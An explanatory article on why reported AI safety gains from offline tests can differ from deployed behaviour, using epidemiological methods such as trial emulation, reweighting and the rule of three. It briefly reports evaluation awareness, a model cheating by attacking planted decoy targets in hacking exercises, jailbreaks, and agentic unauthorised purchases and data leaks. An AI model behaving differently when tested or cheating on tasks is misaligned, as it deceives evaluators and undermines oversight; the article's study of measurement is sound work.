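# Checking reported AI safety gains against how deployed systems behave

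## What a reported safety gain measures

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish safety results with most new releases, usually in a system card. This document describes how the developer trained the model, which tests it ran and which safeguards it put in place. Developers often compare the new model with the old one and report, for example, that it gives fewer disallowed answers or misleads users less often. These are reported gains, meaning safety improvements that a developer credits to a new technique or a new release.

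If a company announces that an update cut undesired responses by 65%, users might get 65% fewer of them or a much smaller reduction, or the behaviour might be so rare that no single user would notice the change. The effect depends on what the company tested, which prompts it used, what it counted as a failure, and how common failures were before the update. Most of the direct evidence on these points comes from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and dates from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's system cards contain the figures that best illustrate the basic distinctions.

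### The model and the system around it

Training produces a model, a program that takes in text and generates a response. Few people use the model on its own. The developer adds written instructions (the system message) before each conversation, connects the model to tools such as web search or a code editor, and filters inputs and outputs. Deployed behaviour is what this complete system does with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several such layers: classifiers that monitor the model's output as it is generated and can stop an unsafe answer midway, scans that block unsafe outputs in certain conversations, automated systems that look for patterns across many conversations, and enforcement against particular users. A user whose harmless request triggers the cyber safeguards can also retry it on a less capable model. OpenAI calls these measures together its safety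 stack.

Most published safety figures come from an earlier point in this chain. In an offline evaluation, the developer runs a model on a fixed or simulated set of prompts, and a grader (a person or another model) labels each response as acceptable or not. A measurement on production traffic applies the same kind of label to real conversations and tasks that the deployed system handled. OpenAI ran its main tests of disallowed content with the system-level safeguards off, to learn how the model behaves without them. That is reasonable for a developer to test, but users interact with the model and its safeguards together.

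The surrounding system can change the size of a gain as well as the level of risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which several models did tasks in realistic workplace applications, such as email and project management. OpenAI counted bad outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask the user for approval. Without the policy, the older GPT-5.6 Sol produced a bad outcome in 18.8% of cases and the new Astra in 3.4%, a reduction of 82%. With the policy, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, a reduction of just over 60%. The gain was smaller because the policy already prevented many of the older model's bad outcomes. It made little difference to Astra, whose rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Both comparisons are still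 offline tests, on tasks that OpenAI deliberately made adversarial.

### Stating the size of a change

An effect size says how large a change is. Write *p*₀ for the failure rate of the old release and *p*₁ for that of the new one. There are three common ways to compare them:

- the difference in rates, *p*₀ − *p*₁, in percentage points;
- the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀;
- the percentage reduction, 100 × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / *p*₀.

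The ratio and the percentage reduction give the same information, since a ratio of 0.65 is a reduction of 35%. Neither measures how common the failure was.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, give rates for the same models on difficult test prompts and in live ChatGPT use. For harassment, meaning abusive or threatening content aimed at a person or group, the move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 looks like this:

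| | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Difference | Ratio | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult test prompts | 29.4% | 19.0% | 10.4 points | 0.65 | 35% |
| Live responses | 0.0704% | 0.0560% | 0.0144 points | 0.80 | 20% |

OpenAI could truthfully have announced a 35% cut in harassment, or a cut of ten percentage points. In live use the change came to about 14 fewer violating responses in every 100,000. The difference in points obviously cannot carry over from the first row to the second, because live harassment was nowhere near 10% to start with. The percentage reduction at least could have carried over, and here it shrank from 35% to 20%. (The live figures cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, among others.)

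Medicine has long struggled with the difference between relative and absolute changes in risk. A treatment that lowers a patient's risk from 10% to 5% halves it, and so does one that lowers it from 2% to 1%, but the first spares five people in a hundred and the second only one. According to *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, a paper about teaching this distinction, both laypeople and health professionals find the relative figure larger and more convincing. Relative figures can also make bad news look worse than it is. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5, which meant a rise from 0.05% to 0.07%, or two more responses in 10,000. It also forecast a fall of "roughly 40%" in harmful mental-health responses, from 0.03% to 0.02%, though those rounded rates give a fall of a third. When rates are this low, rounding to two decimal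 places can change the relative figure considerably.

The size of a reported gain also depends on what the developer counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives two figures for factual accuracy, both from conversations in which users had complained of errors. Individual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. In a hypothetical case where each response makes 10 claims and each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of responses contain an error. If the error rate per claim falls by 23% but each response makes 13 claims, about 40% of responses still contain an error. A user who checks single facts would notice the improvement, but one who needs a whole answer to be right would hardly see it.

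### Hard prompts and representative prompts

Failure rates can differ between sets of prompts even more than gains do. On deliberately hard harassment prompts, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, so about 18% of its responses broke the rules. In the same system card, OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's responses would potentially violate the harassment policy on prompts representative of ordinary use. The first rate is about 320 times the second.

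Both figures can be right, because one is the failure rate among conversations that OpenAI picked for their difficulty and the other is the rate across all conversations, the great majority of which have nothing to do with harassment. If one prompt in 320 were as hard as those in the test set, and the model never failed on the rest, the two figures would be exactly consistent. Prompts in real traffic surely vary more in difficulty than this example assumes.

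The smaller number also differs somewhat from the rate users see. OpenAI estimated it by deployment simulation, replaying real past conversations and having the new model write the next response. The estimate covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected the rate in production to be lower because the rest of the safety stack would catch some violations. It also warned that the method was experimental and sometimes showed significant bias.

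OpenAI tests on hard prompts because, by the time of GPT-5 in August 2025, its recent models handled the older, standard prompts almost perfectly. It wrote that those scores no longer gave a useful signal of incremental change, and it built a harder set from production conversations, around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Telling two models apart takes far fewer prompts with such a set than with a random sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), its first to include estimates from representative prompts, states that error rates on the hard set do not represent average production traffic.

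Choosing prompts this way can exaggerate a reported gain. If two models each fail on 1% of all prompts, but on partly different ones, the newer model will look much safer when both are tested only on the prompts the older one failed, even though it is no safer overall. OpenAI acknowledges a version of this for one set of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving harmful help. It had designed them to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to refuse less often than Astra. Astra's improvement may still be real, and OpenAI's other tests also suggest that it is. But part of any gain on such a set may come from how the developer chose the prompts.

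Comparing figures from different system cards is riskier still. For harassment on representative prompts, the GPT-5.4 card implies a rate of about 47 per 100,000 responses, the GPT-5.5 card gives 56, and the GPT-5.6 card gives 8.6. That is a rise of a fifth followed by a fall of 85%, but most of the fall probably comes from a change in how harassment was measured. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with the same method, harassment was not among the categories that changed significantly. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since the previous card that it could not fairly check the old estimates.

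### When a test finds no failures

A developer hopes to find no cases of the most serious failures. If it checks 100,000 responses and finds none, the true rate could still be above zero. If each response has the same small chance *p* of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* responses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A true rate above about 3 in 100,000 would therefore have produced at least one case at least 95% of the time, so the rate is probably lower than that.

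Statisticians know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to use it when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The rule works for any *n* above about 30. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that it also applies to subgroups. The limit for a subgroup is much looser. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 clean responses went to teenagers, the rate for teenagers could still be as high as 1.5 in 1,000.

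Three in 100,000 is a low rate, but on a service that produced 100 million responses a day it would allow up to 3,000 failures daily. Ordinary sampling is unlikely to catch very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a sample of one million would probably miss. The chance of missing it, calculated with the formula, is about 90%. A developer would need 30 million conversations without a single case to show with the usual confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10 million.

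All this assumes that the grader catches every failure. Williams and colleagues were more cautious when they searched about 700,000 live responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that they would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Their upper limit was 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the 0.4 that the rule of three would have given.

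The limit also holds only for the kind of prompt in the sample. GPT-5.4 passed every extremism prompt in OpenAI's hard set, yet Williams and colleagues found 4.6 extremism violations per 100,000 responses in live use. The set may have only 53 prompts, which would fit later models' scores of 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981. If so, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above roughly 6% on prompts of that sort. In a test described in the Astra card, OpenAI planted decoy targets near very difficult hacking exercises to see whether a model would cheat by attacking them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did, but OpenAI notes that a zero in such an unusual setting is limited evidence about other tasks.

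### Two meanings of "benchmarking"

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks to run a model on, with a rule for scoring the results. OpenAI calls its hard prompts "Production Benchmarks", which can mislead, because the prompts come from production but OpenAI runs the test offline.

Epidemiologists use "benchmarking" differently, to mean a systematic comparison between an observational analysis, which uses records of ordinary care, and a randomised trial that aims to answer the same question (*Prospective benchmarking of an observational analysis in the SWEDEHEART registry*). The trial is more trusted because chance decides who gets the treatment. In *Benchmarking Observational Analyses Before Using Them to Address Questions*, Matthews, Dahabreh and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for a procedure that removes the clot from a blocked heart artery. A trial had found that the procedure made no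 difference to deaths or further heart attacks within a year. After their analysis of Swedish patient records agreed, they used the records to study three years of follow-up and groups of patients the trial had underrepresented.

The equivalent for a reported safety gain would be to compare the offline figure with a measurement on production traffic. A high score on an AI benchmark involves no such comparison. *Endocrine therapies and mortality risk in postmenopausal women with breast cancer* argues that comparing two studies is pointless if they address different questions, even when their results match. The failure rate of a model tested without its safeguards, on prompts its developer picked for difficulty, answers a different question from the failure rate of the whole system in ordinary use.

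## When a test result should match real use

A developer can sometimes adjust a test result so that it estimates the same quantity as a measurement of live use. Epidemiologists do this when they check estimates from patient records against a trial. In *Randomized trials and their observational emulations*, Dahabreh, Steingrimsson and colleagues (2022) worked out what must be true for the two to agree, and how much we can conclude when they disagree.

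### Trials and patient records

Dahabreh and colleagues consider a randomised trial of two treatments and a study of patient records that copies its entry rules, treatments and outcome. They describe each patient in either study with four variables:

- *X*, the patient's characteristics before treatment, such as age or earlier illness;
- *A*, the treatment;
- *S*, the source of the data, which is 1 for the trial and 0 for the records;
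- *Y*, the outcome, such as whether the patient died within a year.

To keep the argument simple, they assume that every patient takes the assigned treatment, nobody drops out and all measurements are correct. They ask what would happen, on average, to the patients in the records if they all received treatment *a*.

The obvious way to estimate this uses only the records. Researchers sort the patients into groups with the same characteristics and find the average outcome of those in each group who received *a*. They then average over the groups, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the patients in the records. Dahabreh and colleagues write the result as φ(*a*). Their alternative, χ(*a*), takes each group's average outcome from the trial but keeps the weights from the records. In symbols, where E stands for an average:

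φ(*a*) = E[ E[*Y* | *X*, *S* = 0, *A* = *a*] | *S* = 0 ]

χ(*a*) = E[ E[*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1, *A* = *a*] | *S* = 0 ]

The inner average is the average outcome within each group, and the outer average combines these according to the mix of patients in the records. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* that demographers were already reweighting results this way in the 1930s.

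Reweighting can change a result substantially. A trial of 8,864 American patients with stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open, compared 12 and 30 months of treatment with two anti-clotting drugs. The longer treatment lowered the risk of a clot in the stent by 1.01 percentage points. Patients in a national registry were older and had more other illnesses than those in the trial. *Extending Inferences from Randomized Controlled Trials to Target Populations* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that reweighting the trial to resemble the registry shrank the benefit to 0.40 points, with a margin of error that included zero, and raised the added risk of serious bleeding from 0.89 points to 1.15.

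For φ and χ to agree, Dahabreh and colleagues require seven conditions. In plain words:

1. Treatment *a* is the same thing in the trial as in ordinary care, and being in the trial affects patients only through the treatment.
2. Within each group, trial patients who received one treatment are comparable with those who received another.
3. In the trial, patients in every group had some chance of receiving each treatment.
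4. Within each group, patients in the records who received one treatment are comparable with those who received another.
5. In ordinary care, patients in every group had some chance of receiving each treatment.
6. Within each group, trial patients are comparable with patients in the records.
7. Every group appears in both the trial and the records.

"Comparable" here means that two sets of patients would have the same outcomes if they received the same treatment, which statisticians call exchangeability. Randomisation makes the treatment groups within a trial comparable. Patients in the records who received different treatments may not be comparable, because doctors choose treatments for reasons that the records may leave out. If doctors give a new drug mostly to frail patients, for example, the drug will look worse than it is. This problem is called confounding. People who volunteer for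 trials may also differ from other patients with the same recorded characteristics. If they don't, an effect found in the trial should also hold for the patients in the records, a property called transportability.

When all seven conditions hold, φ and χ estimate the same quantity by different routes, so they should differ only by chance. The average outcomes within each group should match too, which is a stricter check that researchers can run on their data. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Dahabreh and colleagues set out the possibilities for a case where the only doubts are about confounding in the records and about whether trial patients resemble the others:

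| Are the records free of confounding? | Do trial patients resemble those in the records? | Are the results from the records sound? | What should the comparison show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| No | Yes | No | Disagreement |
| Yes | No | Yes | The comparison is not valid |
| No | No | No | The comparison is not valid |

A team that finds a clear disagreement could be in any of the bottom three rows, and in one of those the records gave the right answer. No analysis of the same data can settle which row applies, which Dahabreh and colleagues call "somewhat sobering". Researchers can narrow the possibilities only by making more assumptions. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023), for instance, assumes that effects carry over from the trial to the records, so that any disagreement must come from confounding, and then calculates the least confounding that could explain it.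 If the effects do not carry over, this method wrongly attributes the disagreement to confounding.

### From patients to releases

Dahabreh and colleagues wrote about medicine, so applying their framework to releases of an AI system is an adaptation. The treatment *A* is the release, old or new. *S* is 1 for an offline test and 0 for real use. *X* is the context, or kind of conversation, such as a request for help with code or a message from someone in distress. *Y* is 1 if the grader flags the response and 0 otherwise. For the new release, χ is the failure rate that the test predicts for real use after reweighting to the real mix of contexts, and φ is the failure rate in production traffic.

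The conditions on the trial itself are easy to meet because a developer can give every test prompt to both releases. A doctor comparing two alternative operations can give each patient only one of them. The other conditions are harder to meet.

The tested system has to be the one that users get. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials*, give an example from medicine, surgery for obesity, which seems to go better in hospitals that do a lot of it. Trials often use only such hospitals, so a patient elsewhere may get a different operation under the same name. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, makes the same complaint about AI. The system a developer tests and the one a customer uses may differ in tools, instructions and filters, but both are called "the model", and people take the shared name as proof that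 they are the same.

Even the model may differ between the test and real use. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a system that could switch to another model for individual messages in a sensitive or emotional conversation, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). If one model fails in 5% of distress conversations, and the system passes half of them to a model that fails in 1%, users would see a failure rate of 3%. Medical researchers similarly distinguish the treatment a patient was assigned from the one the patient took. Dahabreh, Robertson and Hernán (2022), in *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment*, show that when trial patients and ordinary patients stick to their treatments to different degrees, it may be impossible to carry over the effect of assigning a treatment from one group to the other. A developer therefore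 has to decide whether to measure the release that a user selected or the model that replied.

The model should also behave the same whether or not it is being tested. People react to being in a study. Dahabreh and colleagues describe a sleep experiment in which researchers randomly chose whom to ask for informed consent, then gave everyone a placebo. The people who had not gone through the consent process rated their sleep better. The equivalent worry for a model is evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises a test and behaves differently.

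This condition turns out to be stricter than necessary. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, showed that a treatment effect can still carry over if being in the trial changes outcomes by the same amount, or by the same ratio, under both treatments. Suppose a test shows failures in some context falling from 20% to 5%. What users experience depends on how testing affects each release:

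| Effect of being tested | Old release in real use | New release in real use | Difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 75% |
| Halves the failure rate of both | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 75% |
| Takes 10 points off both | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 50% |
| Takes 10 points off the new release only | 20% | 15% | 5 points | 25% |

If both releases fail half as often in testing as in real use, the test understates how often users see failures, but the reported 75% reduction is still correct. If only the new release behaves better under test, both the percentage and the absolute difference between the failure rates are wrong. A developer cannot assume that two releases react to testing in the same way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied from model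 to model.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes it a minimum requirement that test inputs represent those in deployment. With reweighting, a weaker requirement is enough. The test can contain far too much distress, as long as it includes some of every context that occurs in real use and someone knows how common each one is. Reweighting cannot make up for a context that the test left out. Williams and colleagues list several ways new contexts can appear after a release, including new applications, world events and new tools connected to the model. Their simulation also regenerates only one response at a time, so it may miss how a user and a new model react to each other, although simulating more turns made no meaningful difference in their preliminary experiments.

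Within each context, the test prompts have to be about as hard as the real ones. OpenAI's hard prompts are deliberately harder, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, from October 2025, describes the same choice for tests on sensitive conversations. Weighting distress by its share of real use corrects for how common it is, but doesn't make the test prompts any easier.

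Users of the old and the new release have to be comparable as well. If a company gives a new release to paying subscribers first, and they bring easier requests, the release will look safer than it is. The same can happen when a company compares two months and its users' concerns have changed in between. The context labels must therefore capture both whatever makes real conversations differ from test prompts and whatever makes one release's users differ from the other's. Each release also needs some live traffic in every context. If the company sent all distress messages to the new release, nobody could observe how the old one would have handled them.

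Finally, the same grader has to score both the test responses and the real ones. Williams and colleagues fixed their graders' instructions before release and applied the same graders to real responses afterwards. This removes one obvious source of disagreement, but the same grader can still make different errors on different sets of responses. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes how this happens when prompts are identical but a new model writes in a different style or at greater length, and the grader is biased for or against that style.

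### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Conversations come in two contexts, ordinary and distress, and the new release is better only in distress:

| Context | Old release fails | New release fails | Share of the test | Share of real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 99% |
| Distress | 20% | 5% | 50% | 1% |

On the test, the old release fails 10.05% of the time, halfway between 0.1% and 20%, and the new one 2.55%. The developer announces a 75% reduction. In real use the rates are:

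- old release: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.299%
- new release: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.149%

That is a reduction of 50%. In each context, both releases behave in real use exactly as they did on the test, and the whole gap between the test result and this one comes from the mix of contexts. An outsider who saw only the two percentages might wrongly suspect that the new release was gaming the test or that the developer had exaggerated. If the developer weights the test's failure rates for each context 99 to 1, it gets 0.299% and 0.149%, the same as in production traffic. In the framework's terms, χ and φ agree for both releases.

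Now suppose that the new release's failure rate in real use comes out at 0.249% instead. The test, properly reweighted, predicted 0.149%, so something has gone wrong. One possibility is that the new release fails in 15% of real distress conversations and not in 5%, perhaps because it recognised the test or because real distress is harder than the prompts were. Another is that the release performs just as the test promised but distress has risen to about 3% of use without anyone measuring it. Both give the same overall rate:

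| Explanation | New release fails in distress | Distress as a share of use | Old release's rate in the same traffic | True reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test overstated the gain | 15% | 1% | 0.299% | 17% |
| Distress became more common | 5% | 3.04% | 0.705% | 65% |

A before-and-after comparison of the overall rate would show the same 17% fall, from 0.299% to 0.249%, whether distress has become more common or the test overstated the gain. In the first case, 17% badly understates the release's effect, because the previous release would by now be failing more than twice as often as before. In the second, 17% is right, and the developer should find out why its test was wrong.

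To tell the two explanations apart, the developer has to count all the responses to people in distress, not just the failures. In a sample of 100,000 responses, both explanations imply about 150 flagged responses to people in distress, but one implies 1,000 distress responses in total and the other about 3,000. The sample also has to be large. In 1,000 responses, rates of 0.149% and 0.249% mean an average of 1.5 and 2.5 failures, and chance alone easily produces a difference of one.

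Suppose the developer counts failures in real use and finds that the new release fails in 15% of distress responses. The developer still cannot be sure that the model behaves differently outside the test, because "distress" may be too broad a category. If the release fails on 2% of mild cases and 32% of severe ones, its failure rate will be 5% in a test where 10% of distress cases are severe, and about 15% in real use where 43% are severe. The difference would again come from the mix of contexts, this time within a category the developer had treated as uniform.

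*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested systems that answer when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, the precision of a system with outdated settings fell to 0.753. Reweighting to the exact new mix restored precision to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half the requests. When the mix stayed the same but the right answers within it changed, reweighting could not help because it corrects only for changes in the mix. Recalibrating with fresh labels helped when the change in right answers was moderate, but when it was larger, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether.

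### Why percentage reductions need not carry over

In the example, the new release cut failures in distress by 75% and left ordinary failures unchanged, both on the test and in real use. Yet the overall reduction fell from 75% on the test to 50% in real use. A result that Colnet and colleagues extend from earlier work explains the drop. The overall ratio of failure rates is an average of the ratios in each context, weighted by each context's share of the old release's failures, not its share of conversations. Distress accounted for 99.5% of those failures on the test, so the overall reduction was 99.5% of 75%, or about 75%. In real use, distress accounted for only 67% of them, so the reduction was 67% of 75%, or 50%.

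The difference in rates is simpler to calculate, because each type of conversation is weighted only by its share of the total. Distress conversations made up half the test but 1% of real use, so their 15-point gain produced an overall gain of 7.5 points in the test and 0.15 points in real use.

For this reason, Colnet and colleagues consider differences easier to carry from one population to another. A researcher needs to know about the contexts in which the *gain* varies, but can ignore those that only affect how common failures are. Suppose 2% of real conversations are questions about drug doses, which the test left out and both releases get wrong 10% of the time. The old release's failure rate is then 0.497% and the new one's is 0.347%. The difference is still 0.15 points, but the relative reduction has shrunk to 30% because both rates now include drug-dose failures that the update didn't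 affect.

All this assumes that the gain within each context is the same on the test as in real use. If real distress conversations are easier than the test prompts, the gain can't be the same both as a percentage reduction and as a difference in points. Suppose the failure rate on the test falls from 20% with the old release to 5% with the new one, but the old release fails in only 8% of real distress conversations. If the 75% reduction carries over, the new release fails in 2% of them. If the 15-point difference carries over, its failure rate is minus 7%, which is impossible. Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022) prove the general point in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population*. Let the old failure rate be *p* on the test and *q* in real use, and let *r* be the ratio of the new rate to the old in both. The differences are *p*(1 − *r*) and *q*(1 − *r*), which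 are equal only if the old release fails equally often in both settings (*p* = *q*) or the update didn't change the failure rate (*r* = 1).

Someone who wants to predict real use from a test must therefore choose between the ratio and the difference. Some medical evidence supports the ratio. Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials*, cite several studies in which relative effects were more stable than absolute ones across patients with different risks. Colnet and colleagues use a classic example in which drugs for high blood pressure cut strokes by 40% in people at either moderate or mild risk, so only the ratio carried over. Dahabreh and colleagues accept that most epidemiologists expect ratios to carry over, but see "no logical reason" why they should in general. They recommend deciding case by case.

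Which measure of an update's effect stays stable across settings depends on how the update works. If it stops a fixed share of failures wherever they occur, the percentage reduction in failures will be stable. An update that does damage may follow a different pattern, which Colnet and colleagues illustrate with Russian roulette. One round kills one in six of the players who would otherwise have lived, however healthy or ill they were, so the proportional fall in survival is stable. An update might likewise spoil one in every 1,000 responses that would have been fine. The failure rate would then double in ordinary conversations, from 0.1% to 0.2%, but rise only from 20% to 20.08% in conversations with people in distress. Reported as a percentage increase in failures, the same fault would be about 100% in the first setting and 0.4% in the second.

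A single overall ratio is especially risky when a developer uses it to estimate how many failures an update has prevented. Shook-Sa and colleagues faced a similar problem when they used records of women who had received hormone-blocking treatment for breast cancer to estimate how many more would have died without it. Their method divides the death rate among treated women by the ratio from the trials. It works if that ratio is the same in both populations, or if researchers apply a separate ratio to each type of patient. In the distress example, the new release fails 0.149% of the time in real use, and the overall ratio on the test was 0.254. Dividing the failure rate by the ratio gives an estimate of 0.587% for the old release, but the true figure is 0.299%. The developer would therefore estimate that the update prevented almost three times as many failures as it did. With a separate ratio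 for each context, the same method gives exactly 0.299%.

The gap between the 35% and 20% cuts in harassment from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 might mean that the update worked less well outside the test, or only that live failures came from other kinds of request, on which the two models differed less. To tell which, an outsider would need to know the failure rate for each kind of request and how often each kind occurs. Reynolds argues that whoever reports a test result should keep the detail that later users of it will need. If a developer published only the 75% in the worked example, readers couldn't work out the 50%.

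### When agreement misleads

Dahabreh and colleagues find agreement persuasive when the study of records closely imitates the trial, uses detailed data and estimates the same quantity with comparable methods. Even then, agreement alone proves nothing, because errors can cancel. Suppose the test predicts a failure rate of 0.149% for the new release and production traffic shows 0.1495%. Few developers would investigate further. But the release might be failing in 0.05% of ordinary conversations, half the rate on the test, and in 10% of distress conversations, double the rate on the test. These errors nearly cancel in the average, so the developer wouldn't notice that the release serves people in distress much worse than the test predicted.

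A mistake about behaviour can also offset a mistake about usage. If the release really fails in 15% of distress conversations but distress makes up only 0.33% of use, the overall rate is again 0.149%. Williams and colleagues found something similar when they split the error in their own forecasts into two parts, one caused by differences between their simulation and the live system and the other by changes in what users were asking. The two errors could have opposite signs and "partially cancel". Fixing only one of them can therefore make a forecast less accurate.

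Checking each context separately guards against this, provided that the developer has thought of the right contexts. *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (Hussain, Shih and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test that does not need a list of groups in advance. It searches across all the recorded characteristics for places where a trial and a set of records disagree, and identifies the patients concerned. It compares treatment effects rather than raw outcomes, so it does not report a disagreement merely because one population was sicker to begin with. For releases, this would mean comparing the gain in each context, and accepting a test with harder prompts as long as the gain is the same. When the method finds a disagreement, it cannot tell whether the cause is confounding or an effect that fails to carry over, which is the same ambiguity as in Dahabreh's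 table.

Comparing a test with live use cannot reveal an error that both share. Suppose a grader correctly measures a 20% failure rate in the old release's answers to people in distress. The new release's true failure rate is 10%, but its bad answers are gentler in tone and the grader misses half of them, so it reports 5% both on the test and in production traffic. The two measurements agree, but they show a 75% reduction in failures when the real reduction is 50%. Using the same grader for both is otherwise good practice, but here it hides the error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes checking the grader against a sample of more trusted labels for each model separately. If the grader's errors do not average out to zero for the new model, the developer should recalibrate it or stop quoting failure rates based on it.

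## What trials and practice have shown in medicine and public policy

In medicine and public policy, effects often shrink between the first report and wide use. This can happen because researchers published mainly the trials that went well. It can also happen because the people in ordinary use differ from those in the trial, or because they receive a weaker form of the treatment. Selective publication and differences between groups can also distort reported AI safety gains. Weak delivery matters less for AI, because a model update is the same for every user who gets it.

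### Selective publication

A nudge, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, is an attempt to change what people do without forbidding anything or offering them much money. Many governments have set up "nudge units" to try nudges. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared randomised trials by two of the largest American units with trials from academic journals. All the trials measured whether people did something specific, such as getting vaccinated or joining a savings plan.

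| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Average rise in take-up | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| The same rise as a percentage | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median number of people given each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median effect a trial could reliably detect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The average effect in the government trials was about a sixth of the average in the journals when measured in percentage points, or about a quarter when measured as a percentage increase. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the percentage-point gap to selective publication, made worse by trials that had a low chance of detecting a real effect (low statistical power). Differences between the nudges account for most of the rest.

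Small trials and selective publication can together make an effect look much larger than it is. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, and many teams test it in trials as small as the typical academic one. Their estimates will scatter widely around 1.4, and only those above about 4.4 points, roughly one in eleven, will be statistically significant. If journals publish only those, the average published effect will be about 5.5 points, nearly four times the true one, even though every team did its work honestly. In trials as large as the typical government one, almost every estimate would be significant, so publishing only significant results would inflate the average very little.

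The academic papers appear to have been selected for significant results. Judged by the most significant result in each, nine papers narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance and only two narrowly missed it. In their 2020 working paper, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials with no significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as other trials. Correcting for this reduced the average effect in the journals from 8.7 points to 3.2, with a wide margin of error. Journals may not be the cause, since researchers may never write up a disappointing trial.

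Sixteen of the government trials were also written up as academic papers, and these showed equally strong signs of selection. Their average effect was still about 1 point, close to that of the full set, because the trials were large.

The 70% figure depends on a statistical model, and the causes overlap. Academic researchers more often approached people in person, which seems to work better than a letter or an email, but in-person trials also tend to be small. In the working paper, differences between the nudges could explain two thirds of the gap if statistical power was ignored, while selective publication could explain all of it.

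DellaVigna and Linos also asked 237 people, mostly academics, students and practitioners, to guess the average effect in the government trials. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the true figure. The median guess among staff of nudge units, who had seen more of the unpublished results, was 1.95 points.

AI developers can select results in the same way. A system card describes the model that a company decided to release, and readers may never learn which other training methods the company tried. Small test sets make this worse. Suppose two releases are equally safe, and a developer compares them in twelve categories of harm, with the releases differing on just five prompts in each. The chance that all five favour the new release is 1 in 32 for any one category, so the chance that this happens in at least one category is nearly one in three. A developer that publicised only that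 category might report that failures had fallen from five to none.

OpenAI's system cards include some unwelcome results, such as the forecast rise in disallowed sexual content with GPT-5.6 Sol, though they may leave out others. The nudge units went further and kept a record of every trial, whatever the result. A developer could do something similar by naming its tests in advance and publishing all the scores.

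### Comparing different people

Differences between groups of people can cause errors much larger than the effect under study. In the 1970s, the US National Supported Work programme gave jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to disadvantaged people chosen at random from qualified applicants. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, compared the applicants who were chosen with those who were not, and estimated that the programme raised annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

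LaLonde then set aside the trial's control group and compared the trainees with people from two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to do. A simple comparison with one survey suggested that the programme had reduced men's earnings by more than $15,000 a year. The men in that survey had been earning about six times as much as the trainees before the programme began. After adjustment for age, schooling and race, the estimated loss was still about $8,000. Other methods and comparison groups gave different estimates, including a gain of about $1,700.

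Comparing the trainees with one group of women from the surveys put the benefit of training at roughly $3,000, about 3.5 times the trial's figure. The group had seemed like an ideal comparison because the women had been on welfare and out of work, their earlier earnings were similar to the trainees', and the choice of method barely changed the result. LaLonde found it hard to see how a researcher could have chosen between the two estimates without knowing which came from the trial.

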